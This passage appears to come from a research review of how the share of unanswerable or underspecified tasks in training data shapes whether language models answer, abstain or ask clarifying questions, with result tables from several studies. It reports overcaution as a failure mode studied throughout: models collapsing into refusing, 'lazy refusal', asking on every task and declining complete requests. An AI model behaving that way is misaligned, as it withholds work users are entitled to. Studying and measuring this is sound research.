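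After supervised training, the same reinforcement learning taught the agent almost no abstention. It abstained on 0.1% of questions at a 10% unanswerable share and 1.8% at 30%, and its accuracy rose slightly. The sessions it had imitated were all successful, so it had practically never seen a refusal and rarely tried one. With 16 attempts in each GRPO group, an agent that abstains once in 1,000 attempts produces an abstention to reward in about 1.6% of groups. Zhang, Fan and colleagues had removed from training the questions the agent always or never solved, since these teach it nothing. The agent also learns nothing from an unanswerable question if it guesses on all 16 attempts, so most of the unanswerable share probably had no effect on the model.

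Both reinforcement-learning runs used the same reward, shares and original model. Developers therefore can't choose the share without knowing how often the model abstains at the start. A 30% mix that has one effect on a checkpoint could have the opposite effect on a later checkpoint of the same model.

### From all answering to all abstaining

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three studies to cover the full range. Its models receive a question with a passage and must answer from the passage alone or say "I don't know". Some passages contain the evidence needed to answer, and others have had it removed. The researchers trained models using GRPO with the answering share, the fraction of training passages with enough evidence, set at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

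The model earned +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering when the passage lacked the evidence. When the passage was sufficient, it earned +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The table shows results for two Llama models, averaged over four test sets and ordered by the unanswerable share (100% minus the answering share). "Needed" is the model's abstention rate when the passage lacked the evidence, and "unneeded" is its rate when the passage was sufficient. The criterion is calculated here from those two rates, and a positive value again means the model is reluctant.

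| Unanswerable share | Llama-3.1-8B: needed | Unneeded | Criterion | Llama-3.2-3B: needed | Unneeded | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | n/a | 0.4% | 0.0% | n/a |
| 25% | 62.6% | 5.8% | +0.62 | 48.3% | 4.3% | +0.88 |
| 50% | 86.9% | 14.5% | −0.03 | 80.2% | 18.3% | +0.03 |
| 75% | 83.7% | 15.7% | +0.01 | 88.7% | 33.8% | −0.40 |
| 100% | 94.9% | 74.4% | n/a | 95.8% | 78.2% | n/a |

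Training on only sufficient or only insufficient passages removes an ability the model had before. Before training, the 8B model abstained on 51% of the passages that lacked evidence and the 3B model on 77%. After training on sufficient passages only, both abstained on fewer than 1% of them. Training on insufficient passages only made the models abstain on about three quarters of the sufficient ones. Neither model then gave a correct answer to any question whose insufficient version it had declined, so the models lost the ability to answer as well as the willingness.

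The third model, Qwen3-4B, was harder to train to always answer. Even with no unanswerable questions in training, it abstained on about 26% of the insufficient passages in the two test sets that resemble its training data. With the highest share of unanswerable questions, it abstained on 98% of the sufficient passages.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues find that a balanced mix scores best when a pair passes only if the model answers correctly from the sufficient passage and abstains on the insufficient one. The 8B model passed 62% of pairs at a 50% share, against 49% at 25% and 53% at 75%. Like the selectivity gap, this score favours a threshold near the middle, which an even mix produces. But if only one real passage in ten lacked the evidence, the 8B model trained at 25% would wrongly abstain or wrongly answer about 90 times in 1,000, against about 144 for the model trained at 50%.

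They also describe the effect of the mix as robust to the choice of reward, after repeating the sweep with wrong answers and unneeded abstentions both earning −1. That holds at an even mix, but not for the Llama models at a 75% unanswerable share. At that share, the 8B model passed 67.0% of pairs with the first reward and 1.4% with the second on the test set of ordinary factual passages.

### The sweeps side by side

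Three smaller sweeps cover other kinds of question. *Omni-Persona* (2026) studies personalization, using reinforcement learning to train a 3B model that handles text, images and sound. As the share of unanswerable questions rose from zero to about half, correct abstention rose from 0.6% to 63.0%, while recall on answerable questions fell. *Omni-Persona* concludes that a fairly small amount of unanswerable data balances abstention and recall better than an even mix.

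*FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a question-answering model for banks. Its supervised fine-tuning experiments varied the share from 10% to 30% in steps of two points, the finest steps of any of these studies. The best share was 22%, and beyond 26% the model abstained on so many answerable questions that recall dropped sharply. *Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs* (2025) found that a 50% share worked best overall in supervised training. Higher shares led to worse answers to answerable questions, and a 20% share led to worse detection of unanswerable ones. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the paper gives less detail about how the comparison worked.

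| Sweep | Training | Unanswerable shares | Abstention as the share rose | Effect on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 7B and 8B models | Reinforcement learning | 0, 1, 10, 30, 50% | 25% or less up to a 1% share, about 75–91% at 10%, higher after that | Small losses at 10%, about 10 points at 50% for two of three models |
| Song and colleagues, 1.5B model | Reinforcement learning | 0, 1, 10, 30, 50% | About 15% up to a 10% share, 90% at 30% | About 6 points lost at 50% |
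| Zhang, Fan and colleagues | Supervised | 0, 10, 20, 30% | 0.0, 10.9, 13.1, 10.7% (answerable questions only) | 53.0% correct falls to 50.5% |
| Zhang, Fan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0, 10, 20, 30% | 0.5, 6.0, 29.3, 52.2% (answerable questions only) | 47.2% correct falls to 30.5% |
| Zhang, Fan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning after supervised training | 0, 10, 20, 30% | 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 1.8% (answerable questions only) | 54.4% correct rises to 55.7% |
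| Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 8B model | Reinforcement learning | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 0.4, 62.6, 86.9, 83.7, 94.9% | Unneeded abstention 0.0, 5.8, 14.5, 15.7, 74.4% |
| *Omni-Persona* | Reinforcement learning | 0 to about 50% | 0.6% rises to 63.0% | Recall falls |
| *FinRAG-12B* | Supervised | 10 to 30% | Best balance at 22% | Recall falls sharply past 26% |
| *Harnessing RLHF* | Supervised | 20%, 50% and others | Best balance at 50% | Worse past 50% |

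The best share ranges from 10% to 50% across these sweeps, but these figures are hard to compare because the best share depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions in the test set, which differs between sweeps.

### Where the threshold formula holds and where it fails

The formula from the previous section, in which the odds of an underspecified episode set how much evidence the model needs, correctly predicts the direction of the change in nearly every row and the size in some. Going from a 25% share to 50%, or from 50% to 75%, triples the odds that a passage lacks evidence. For a model as sensitive as the 3B Llama, with a d′ of about 1.7, each tripling should lower the criterion by about 0.65, or 1.3 over both steps. The measured fall was 1.28. With this reward, the formula also predicts a criterion near zero at an even mix, which is what both Llama models showed.

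The 8B model only partly fits this prediction. Its criterion fell by 0.65 between 25% and 50%, a little more than the predicted 0.55, but didn't fall at all between 50% and 75%. The paper doesn't explain why, and a single training run could deviate that much by chance.

The jump in Song and colleagues' 1.5B model is a bigger problem. With a d′ of 1.5, the model's abstention rate should have gone from 15% to about 45% when the share rose from 10% to 30%, but it went to 90%. A model with a much lower d′, about 0.6, could make a jump that large, but it would also abstain on about three quarters of the sound problems, and the 1.5B model's accuracy on those hardly changed.

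A better explanation is that models are slow to start learning any behaviour they rarely try, as described in the previous section. The learning curves support this. The instruction-tuned models often reached their final abstention rates within the first 50 of about 200 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. The 1.5B model's abstention rate began to rise only when the share was 30% or more. It is unclear whether the rate would eventually have risen at 10%.

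The sharp drop in FinRAG-12B's recall past 26% doesn't fit either, and reinforcement-learning dynamics can't explain it because the training was supervised. For a model with a d′ of 2, going from 22% to 26% should move the threshold by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would barely be noticeable. The abstention rate of Zhang, Fan and colleagues' supervised agent deviates in the opposite direction, and stops rising after 10%. In both cases the extra examples probably changed more than the proportions, for instance by showing new kinds of refusal or replacing useful answers, but neither paper tests this.

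### Abstaining and asking as training targets

The sweeps reward a model for ending the episode, but a question can still lead to the right result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained an 8B model to ask questions about software tasks with missing information. With its questions, agents reached 88% of their success rate on fully specified tasks, matching GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on underspecified tasks, the success rate was 12.5 points lower when a task's goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. With the estimated benefit of clarification added, the rate was 5.0 points higher for tasks with missing goals.

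This changes the threshold. Let a again be the chance that the model does the task correctly when it has all the details, g the chance that it guesses a missing detail correctly, and c the penalty for a question. Proceeding earns a × (1 − p + p × g) and asking earns a − c, so asking pays when

p > c / (a × (1 − g))

In the booking example, where a is 1, g is 0.25 and c is 0.1, the model should ask once p passes 13%. With the reward that Song and colleagues used, a model that can abstain should do so once p passes 50%. If the model completes only 30% of such tasks even with every detail, the asking threshold rises to 44% and the abstaining threshold falls to 23%. The model should therefore ask less and abstain more on harder tasks, because it would probably fail them even if its question were answered.

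The search agent's collapse into refusing is therefore a poor guide to how a model trained to ask would behave. An agent that asks still has to do the search, so "lazy refusal" has no direct counterpart, and hard tasks would make questions rarer. A model trained to ask is more likely to collapse into asking on every task. With the booking rewards, a model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart should ask every time once the share passes 13%, whereas an abstaining model with the same success rate should abstain every time only once the share passes 50%.

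A collapse into always asking would also be harder to notice than a collapse into always abstaining. A model that always abstains scores zero on complete tasks, which shows up in any measure of accuracy. A model that always asks can still complete every booking, and in an even mix its average reward is only 0.05 below that of a perfectly selective model, so a developer who tracked only the reward might miss the problem. The shares that worked for abstention, such as 10% or 22%, are also unsafe to copy, because they balance missed gaps against lost answers, whereas unneeded questions mostly just annoy the user.

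The failure to learn anything is more likely to carry over to training models to ask. Every prompt in Song and colleagues' experiment contained the exact phrase that would earn the reward. But a model learning to ask has to question the user about the right detail, use the reply and finish the task, all in one attempt, before asking earns more reward than guessing. If it asks how many people are coming when the time is missing, for example, it is penalized and still has to guess.

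Untreated models also rarely ask or abstain. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, outright refusals were almost as rare as clarifying questions, so models don't start out more inclined to ask than to abstain. Supervised training on fully specified tasks alone could leave an agent in the same position as the search agent after it imitated 5,000 successful sessions, and then even a 30% share of underspecified tasks might never teach it to ask.

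*Abstain-R1* (2026) falls between the two targets. It trains a model on a mix where about 30% of questions are unanswerable, to decline those questions and then say what is missing. The model gets no reply, so the reward covers noticing and stating what is missing but not what the model does with the answer.

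## Which mixes have been used to train models to ask?

Developers who train models to ask, or to choose between asking and acting, have usually each used a single mix. The share of underspecified tasks varies widely between training sets. A question is the better reply in about a seventh of one training set below, and ambiguous requests make up three quarters of another. The three datasets used for CIGAsk, a method covered in the section on rewards, are 16%, 22% and 79% ambiguous. Developers mostly chose their mixes to avoid either a model that hesitates to act or one that never notices missing information.

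### Calling a tool, asking or declining

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built the tool-use benchmark that Dong and colleagues used, along with a matching training set. Each example offers four responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question, or a statement that the model can't help. They kept only questions that need a tool, such as a weather service or a customer database, so the direct answer is always wrong. To make a question that needs a follow-up, they chose one piece of information that the tool requires and had a language model rewrite the question without it. To make a question that the model can't help with, they had the language model write a related question that the tool couldn't answer.

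| Set | Tool call is right | Follow-up question is right | "Unable to answer" is right | Underspecified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1,295 | 1,062 | 1,295 | 29% |
| Training | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| Preference training | 4,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 29% |

For supervised fine-tuning, Ross and colleagues blended the evenly split training set with existing tool-calling data. The best mix overall had two examples with a tool call for each one with a follow-up question or a refusal. If follow-ups and refusals stayed equally common, about a sixth of the examples in that mix had a question as the target.

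The preference-training set has more tool calls because the researchers wanted to avoid "overconservativeness", where a model fails to call a tool when it should. They had seen this after supervised training, when accuracy fell from 57.9% to 51.7% for their 4B model and from 62.2% to 57.5% for their 8B model on the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard where the right tool is available and the request is complete. They also added to this set an equal number of pairs in which a correct tool call is preferred to a damaged one, such as one with a required value removed. With those included, a question is the preferred reply in about 14% of pairs.

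The paper's counts for the 8B model on the When2Call test give the rates below.

| Training of the 8B model | Hit rate | Unneeded-question rate | Selectivity gap | Called the tool when the request was complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-calling data only | 27.1% | 1.5% | 25.6 points | 97.4% |
| Supervised, with When2Call data added | 70.8% | 10.2% | 60.6 points | 88.3% |
| Existing data, then preference training on When2Call | 64.1% | 11.4% | 52.7 points | 76.6% |

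Supervised training on the mix mostly made the model more willing to ask. Its criterion fell from +1.38 to +0.36, while its sensitivity (d′) rose only from 1.55 to 1.82. After preference training, d′ was 1.57, close to the original 1.55.

The preference-trained model also called the tool on fewer complete requests than the supervised one, although its training set was meant to prevent this. The order is reversed on the leaderboard, where the preference-trained 8B model scored 62.5%, slightly above its starting score. The format of the When2Call test may explain part of the conflict, because it measures the probability a model assigns to each of four fixed replies, which can penalize a model that has learned to word its replies differently. When GPT-4 Turbo instead classified replies that the models wrote freely, the preference-trained model's overall score (macro F1, which weights each response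 type equally) rose from 52.4 to 66.1, and the supervised model's rose from 49.4 to 57.1.

Both models also asked questions when the available tools didn't fit the request, so no answer from the user could have helped. The supervised model did this on 29% of such requests, about as often as before training, and the preference-trained model did it on 19%. A mix of only complete and underspecified tasks wouldn't reveal this error.

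### Three ambiguous questions for every clear one

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model on three ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one. The model lists up to five interpretations of a request and answers each, without asking the user to clarify. For example, given "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. Like a model that asks, it has to judge whether a request has more than one reading.

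The original datasets had fewer ambiguous examples than clear ones. Abg-CoQA, which contains conversational questions about a passage, had 741 ambiguous training examples and 5,727 clear ones. Ambrosia, which contains requests for database queries, had 1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 clear. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they made up 75% of each training set. If they kept every clear example, each ambiguous one in Abg-CoQA appeared about 23 times per pass through the data.

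The stated reason is that ambiguous examples are harder and need a stronger learning signal, especially with GRPO-style reinforcement learning, which tends to favour easier examples. The ambiguous examples teach the model when to give several interpretations, with a higher reward for covering more of the valid answers. The clear examples keep it from giving too many, with a penalty for each extra answer.

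Saparina and Lapata also trained without rebalancing, and the table compares the results for Qwen3 4B. Full coverage is the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the model found every valid answer. Precision on clear questions is the percentage of the model's answers that were correct, so extra interpretations lower it.

| Dataset and training | Ambiguous share | Full coverage, ambiguous questions | Precision, clear questions |
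|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA, prompt only | none | 45.5% | 40.6% |
| Abg-CoQA, reinforcement learning | 11% | 15.5% | 82.1% |
| Abg-CoQA, reinforcement learning, ambiguous examples repeated | 75% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| Abg-CoQA, reinforcement learning, clear examples removed | 75% | 59.4% | 37.4% |
| Abg-CoQA, supervised, rebalanced | 75% | 20.3% | 70.6% |
| Ambrosia, prompt only | none | 3.8% | 18.8% |
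| Ambrosia, reinforcement learning | 30% | 9.2% | 81.7% |
| Ambrosia, reinforcement learning, ambiguous examples repeated | 75% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Ambrosia, supervised, rebalanced | 75% | 58.8% | 74.7% |

With the original Abg-CoQA mix, the model learned to give a single answer, and it found all the valid answers to ambiguous questions much less often than before training. When ambiguous questions made up 75% of the mix, it found them more often, but its precision on clear questions was the same as without training, so the clear examples at most kept it from falling. On Ambrosia, the same share raised both measures well above their levels before training. Saparina and Lapata think Ambrosia's database queries are easier to learn from because running a query shows whether it is correct, while the Abg-CoQA reward depends on how many words an answer shares with the reference.

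They defend the low precision by arguing that, in safety-critical uses, extra interpretations are better than silently choosing a wrong one. This is reasonable when an unneeded interpretation takes the user a few seconds to read. But an unneeded question interrupts the task until the user replies, so a developer who trains a model to ask would probably want a lower share than 75%.

### Learning what to ask and when to stop

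*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compares training on what to ask with training on whether to ask at all. The model, based on Qwen3-8B, questions a search tool rather than a user. It gathers evidence for a problem that needs several linked facts, and at each step it either asks another question or stops. A step where evidence is still missing corresponds to an underspecified task, and a step where the model has all the evidence corresponds to a fully specified one.

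The model first imitated good decisions, and then the researchers trained it on two kinds of preference pair:

- Question pairs compare two questions asked at the same step. The researchers sampled eight questions, let the search continue after each, and preferred the one that led to the evidence sooner.
- Stop contrasts compare asking with stopping while evidence is still missing, and always prefer asking. Despite their name, they teach the model to keep going.

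The final mix had 31,473 pairs, 64% of them stop contrasts. Levy and colleagues left out another 4,876 pairs from steps where the evidence was complete, so no pair in the mix favoured stopping. The table shows results on 132 development problems from MuSiQue. The evidence column compares each model with the same model given only a prompt, after a similar number of questions.

| Training | Asked, evidence missing | Asked, evidence complete | Selectivity gap | Extra evidence found | Questions per problem |
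|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 96.4% | 84.7% | 11.7 points | n/a | 6.29 |
| Imitation | 86.8% | 4.9% | 81.9 points | +4.9 points | 3.05 |
| Question pairs | 86.0% | 1.3% | 84.7 points | +16.7 points | 2.47 |
| Stop contrasts | 99.6% | 89.9% | 9.7 points | −0.5 points | 6.95 |
| Both kinds of pair | 94.2% | 57.3% | 36.9 points | +15.7 points | 4.23 |

Training on question pairs made the model's questions more useful but barely changed its decisions about when to stop, compared with imitation alone. Training on stop contrasts alone made the model ask nearly every time without finding more evidence. Training on both kept most of the gain from better questions, but the model asked more often, by 8 points when evidence was missing and by 56 points when nothing was missing.

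Levy and colleagues conclude that models learn what to ask more readily than when to stop. This is partly because their training mix had no pairs that favoured stopping. They also tried to teach stopping more directly, by training a model to decide whether to stop based on whether it had found the fact containing the answer. That model found the fact less often than a comparable model without the extra training, so adding examples of correct stopping may not be enough.

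Their imitation data also show how a developer can change the mix by accident. When evidence was missing, the researchers kept an example only if one of the sampled questions was good enough to imitate. This rule removed 5,030 steps where the right decision was to ask, and left 14,302 examples. The removed steps were the hardest, so the model had little chance to learn to keep asking when a good question is hard to find.

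### Why a single mix can't show what the share does

It is tempting to line up these shares and results and look for the best one, but the studies also differ in model, task, reward and training method, any of which can matter as much as the share. On Abg-CoQA, for instance, reinforcement learning and supervised training both used a 75% share, but one model found all the valid answers to 61.0% of ambiguous questions and the other to 20.3%. (The supervised model listed answers without interpretations, but adding them didn't help.)

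The starting model can matter just as much. Levy and colleagues trained two models on the same 31,473 pairs. Afterwards, the model that had previously only imitated good decisions asked in 7.4% of the steps where the evidence was complete, while the one that had already trained on question pairs asked in 57.3%.

The complete tasks can also differ in difficulty. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) uses both ordinary clear questions sampled from conversations and questions that a language model wrote to be ambiguous but people judged to be clear. For example, "Which one has the best battery life?" seems to need a follow-up question, but it can be answered by comparing all the products. Replacing easy clear questions with hard ones like this could reduce unneeded questions without changing the share of clear questions in the mix.

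In some designs, the mix affects only part of the system. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains a classifier to choose between asking and answering when given a question about an image, and separately uses reinforcement learning to improve the wording of the clarifying questions. The mix of examples for the classifier can therefore change how often the system asks without affecting how well it asks. In *Asking What Matters*, the model always questions a simulated user before any coding starts, so it asks fewer questions than GPT-5 because of how it selects them, not because it has a threshold for asking at all.

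When2Call has a similar problem. Between supervised and preference training, Ross and colleagues changed the method, the proportion of tool calls and the wrong replies that the model learned to avoid. The better leaderboard scores could come from any of these changes.

Two of the comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the share of ambiguous examples. Saparina and Lapata kept the model and reward the same when they removed the rebalancing, but repeating the ambiguous examples also made each pass through Abg-CoQA about 3.5 times longer. The run with clear examples removed helps rule out the extra training as the cause of the improvement, because it had less than a sixth as many examples per pass as the original mix and still reached 59.4% full coverage. The share therefore probably caused most of the improvement, but they tested only 11% and 75%, so it is unknown whether a share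 in between would have kept more of the precision.

Levy and colleagues made an even smaller change. They trained on the same 14,302 imitation examples from the same starting model, but gave the examples of stopping a tenth of their usual weight, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds of missing evidence by ten. On StrategyQA, another of their datasets, the model then asked in 22.1% of the steps where the evidence was complete, up from 9.3%. The threshold formula predicts a larger rise, to about 38%. The comparison is approximate because each model is scored on the steps its own decisions lead to.

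A fair test for models that ask users would use the same starting model, training method, reward, number of training steps and pool of tasks in every run. The controlled abstention experiments in the previous section kept many of these fixed. Every run would also need the same test set, containing both kinds of task, with the hit rate and the unneeded-question rate reported separately. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

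Keeping the number of examples fixed doesn't isolate the effect of the proportion. In a set of 10,000, raising the share of underspecified tasks from 25% to 50% adds 2,500 of them and removes 2,500 fully specified ones. A model might then ask better questions because it has seen more kinds of missing detail. Researchers can avoid this by using the same tasks in every run and changing only their weights, as Levy and colleagues did. In reinforcement learning, they can instead change how often each kind of task comes up.

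## What do matched pairs of the same task add?

A model can do well on a mix of complete and incomplete tasks without learning to recognize missing details, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose a developer takes complete booking requests from a corporate travel desk, where staff write full sentences, and incomplete ones from a chat app. If the complete requests are about 15 words long and the incomplete ones about 7, the model can earn almost all of the reward by asking a question whenever a request is short.

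The rule fails on short requests that are complete and long requests that aren't. "Luca's, 4, Fri 7:30pm" is complete in four words, but the model would ask about it. "Please could you find us a quiet table by the window for four at Luca's this Friday, as it's my mother's birthday" leaves out the time, and the model would guess one. A test set drawn from the same two sources won't reveal the problem, because the rule works there too.

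The threshold formula explains why a model would settle on such a rule. For a given request, the relevant share is the fraction of similar-looking training requests that were incomplete. If 50% of all training requests are incomplete but nearly every short one is, the share for short requests is close to 100%, and the best policy for that training set is to ask about every short request.

### What a pair removes and what it leaves

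A matched pair might consist of the complete request "Book a table for four at Luca's this Friday at 7:30 pm" and the same request without "at 7:30 pm". In a training set made of such pairs, restaurant names, politeness, spelling and topic are equally common in the complete and incomplete requests, so the model can't use them to decide whether to ask.

The idea comes from counterfactual data augmentation, which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced for text classifiers in 2020. They had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment, then trained classifiers on both versions together. Classifiers trained only on the originals did much worse on the edited reviews, which suggests they had relied on words that merely tend to appear alongside praise or criticism.

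Pairing leaves some cues in place, such as length. The incomplete booking request is three words shorter than its twin. Because the model sees only one version at a time, how well length works as a cue depends on how much request lengths vary. If their standard deviation is six words, a model that uses only length separates complete from incomplete requests poorly, with a d′ of 0.5. If every request follows one template and lengths vary by about a word, d′ rises to 3, and the model can usually tell the two versions apart without checking whether a time is given.

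The edit can also leave traces. Deleting "7:30 pm" but not "at" leaves a sentence that ends on a preposition. If a language model repairs the sentence, the trained model may again learn to react to the first model's style. Passing both versions through the same rewriting step helps because they then share a style. A developer can check for leftover cues by training a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart using only length, punctuation and common words. If the classifier succeeds, the larger model can use the same cues.

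### Building the versions

The procedure starts with a complete task and a record of the right outcome.

1. Choose the deciding detail, which is one that changes the right outcome. For the restaurant, the booking system requires a time, and Luca's has several free tables on Friday.
2. Delete the detail and repair the sentence, without changing anything else.
3. Check that the right action flips. The full version should lead to one booking, and the shortened version should fit at least two. If Luca's has a single sitting on Fridays, the action doesn't flip and the pair is useless.
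4. Make a third version by deleting something irrelevant of about the same length, and check that the right action does not flip. If the original request ends with "for my sister's birthday", the developer can delete that and keep the time.

If the training set contains only plain pairs, every request with a missing detail calls for a question, so the model can learn to ask whenever a detail seems to be missing. Once the third version is added, the model has to work out whether the missing detail matters.

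Matched pairs can be checked automatically. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model write 7,137 pairs of safety dilemmas, along with grading criteria and sample replies. The two tasks in each pair differ in one key fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action. A pair passed only if the good sample reply met all the criteria, the bad ones failed as intended, and the model got at least one of the two tasks wrong when it tried them. In a test of email agents, the rate of unethical actions was 9.0% after training on the checked pairs and 20.3% after training on the first drafts, before any checking and revision. Both sets consisted of pairs, so this comparison measures the value of checking them but not what pairing adds.

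### Why pairs alone can fail

The clearest demonstration of the shortcut is in optics. In *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) trained a model that abstains but never asks questions. Their results bear on clarification training only because deleting part of a spectrum resembles deleting part of a request.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.2-billion-parameter model on a mix of tasks that included matched pairs of spectra. Each spectrum lists how much light a material lets through at 29 wavelengths, and the model has to pick the band of wavelengths that contains the lowest value or choose "cannot be determined". One spectrum in each pair is complete, and the other is the same spectrum with its lowest point cut out. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on this type of task from 39% to between 88% and 100%, depending on the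 training run.

They then added the equivalent of the third version, spectra whose only missing values lay outside the range of wavelengths named in the question, so the answer was still there. Several of the trained models lost 54 to 70 points of accuracy on these spectra. They had learned to abstain on truncated input, whether or not the missing part mattered. Longer training on the same data could make this worse. Among models trained on a single table format, the average loss grew from 29 points to 40.

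To remove the shortcut, the researchers added 72 tasks that included both answerable and unanswerable cuts. For a control set, they instead added 62 tasks of the original types, so the two sets were almost the same size (3,736 and 3,696 examples). They trained on each set six times, three times for two passes through the data and three times until accuracy on a held-out set was best. In the table, the gap is the abstention rate on cuts that removed the answer minus the rate on irrelevant cuts, so 100 is ideal.

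| Added training data | Length of training | Gap in abstention, three runs (points) | Change in accuracy after an irrelevant cut, three runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable and unanswerable cuts | Two passes | 96, 94, 90 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Answerable and unanswerable cuts | Best point | 95, 90, 100 | +2, −2, 0 |
| More of the original tasks | Two passes | 47, −10, 12 | −27, −98, −74 |
| More of the original tasks | Best point | −9, 53, 77 | −99, −35, 0 |

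The model avoided the shortcut in all six runs with answerable cuts and kept it in five of the six control runs. A shift in the threshold can't explain the difference. In the control run with a gap of −10, the model abstained slightly more often on irrelevant cuts than on cuts that removed the answer, and no threshold can separate inputs that a model can't tell apart. The added cuts taught the model to notice which part was missing, which it had previously ignored.

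The improvement didn't carry over to spectra of gold nanoparticles, which were not in the training data. After two passes, the two sets produced similar gaps on these spectra, 70 to 73 points with answerable cuts and 58 to 78 without. Accuracy on complete gold spectra fell from 79% before any training to between 52% and 67% after training with answerable cuts. Wang and colleagues call all their comparisons exploratory, and they trained only one small model.

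### Complete tasks that look incomplete

Deletion is one way to make it harder for a model to tell complete tasks from incomplete ones by surface cues alone. Another is to collect complete requests that look incomplete. *A Small Model Asks Better* includes such requests as its hard clear questions, which a language model wrote to be ambiguous but people judged to be clear. For instance, "When are the services of this division available?" looks ambiguous, but the user mentioned working in the Northeast division earlier in the conversation.

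The same process produced many of the ambiguous examples, so you can't tell from the language model's writing style which examples are ambiguous. The examples still aren't matched pairs, because the clear and ambiguous questions come from different conversations. Deleting the line about the Northeast division would produce a true pair.

The training set had 967 ambiguous questions, 1,800 ordinary clear ones and 742 hard clear ones. The researchers trained a 3B model with and without the hard clear questions to measure their effect.

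| Training set | Ambiguous share of training | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, ordinary clear | Asked, hard clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 28% | 84.6% | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| Hard clear examples removed | 35% | 97.1% | 2.5% | 64.6% |

Without the hard examples, the model asked about almost two thirds of the hard clear questions. A developer who tested it only on ordinary clear questions would have seen a rise of one point.

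Removing these examples also raised the ambiguous share from 28% to 35%, which by itself should make the model ask more. That effect is small, though. For a model with a d′ of 2, the threshold formula predicts that the rate of asking on hard clear questions would rise from 12.7% to about 17%. Most of the increase must come from the absence of the hard examples. In the full set, 57% of the training questions that looked ambiguous were truly ambiguous, and after the removal all of them were. Replacing the 742 hard examples with ordinary clear ones would have kept the ambiguous share constant and given a cleaner comparison.

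Larger models have the same difficulty without training. GPT-5.6 Sol, given only instructions, asked for clarification on 93.3% of the ambiguous questions but also on 51.9% of the hard clear ones. This is partly because some of the labels are debatable. When two of the researchers independently labelled 80 questions, they disagreed on four, all among the 20 hard clear ones. A model may therefore be reasonable to ask for clarification on some of these questions.

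In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) use a searcher, which gathers documents, and a generator, which answers from those documents or abstains. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly when the documents are sufficient and for abstaining when they are not. Abstaining is the easier way to earn it, since answering also requires getting the answer right. To keep the generator from abstaining too readily, the researchers added irrelevant or weakly related documents to sufficient sets. This makes the complete examples harder, but the right action is still to answer.

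With cluttered examples in training, Qwen3-8B answered an average of 47.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks. Without them, its average was 2.6 points lower, and its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 5.3 points lower. Park and colleagues turned abstention off for these tests, so the lower scores reflect a weaker ability to answer. They also found that the generator trained without cluttered examples answered less often during training when it should have, so it probably got less practice with difficult evidence.

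They analyse the effect with a simple model. Evidence has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the generator answers when the difficulty is at or below a threshold θ. The weights α, β and γ say how much of the training consists of insufficient evidence, ordinary sufficient evidence and cluttered sufficient evidence. The generator picks θ to maximise

α × (fraction of insufficient evidence it rejects) + β × (fraction of ordinary evidence it answers correctly) + γ × (fraction of cluttered evidence it answers correctly)

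Suppose no ordinary sufficient evidence has a difficulty above 0.6. Without cluttered examples, γ is 0, and raising θ past 0.6 adds no correct answers but makes the generator answer from more insufficient evidence. The best θ is then 0.6 or lower, so the generator abstains on everything harder, including evidence it could have answered from. The best θ never falls as γ grows, and if γ is large enough, it lies above 0.6 because the correct answers on cluttered evidence outweigh the loss from answering on more insufficient evidence.

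In a clarification mix, the cluttered examples would be long, untidy requests that contain every needed detail. However, the proof holds the model's answering skill fixed and assumes accurate labels, whereas Park and colleagues label evidence using a text match that can wrongly mark it as sufficient or insufficient. Adding cluttered examples also lowers the share of insufficient ones, so in practice the effects of the two changes are mixed.

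### Training on the contrast itself

Matched pairs can serve as ordinary training data, or the training method can compare the two versions of a task directly. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares them directly, for assistants that call tools. The researchers started with dialogues in which the user's first message contains every argument the tool needs. A language model then removed arguments from the message and wrote the questions and answers that would recover them. For another version, the researchers removed the tool from the list of available tools, so that the right reply was to decline.

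The preferred dialogue for one version then serves as the rejected dialogue for another. When the booking has no time, asking "What time?" is preferred to booking at once, and when it has a time, the preference reverses. A model that always asks or never asks can't satisfy both comparisons.

To check whether these comparisons mattered, Jung and colleagues also trained a model by imitation, using only the preferred dialogues. Both versions started from the same 8B model, which already had some supervised training in tool use. The table gives their scores on a Korean benchmark.

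| Training | Correct tool call | Asked when an argument was missing | Declined when no tool fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.3% | 63.9% | 82.6% |
| Imitation of preferred dialogues | 45.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| Preference training on the pairs | 85.7% | 80.6% | 87.0% |
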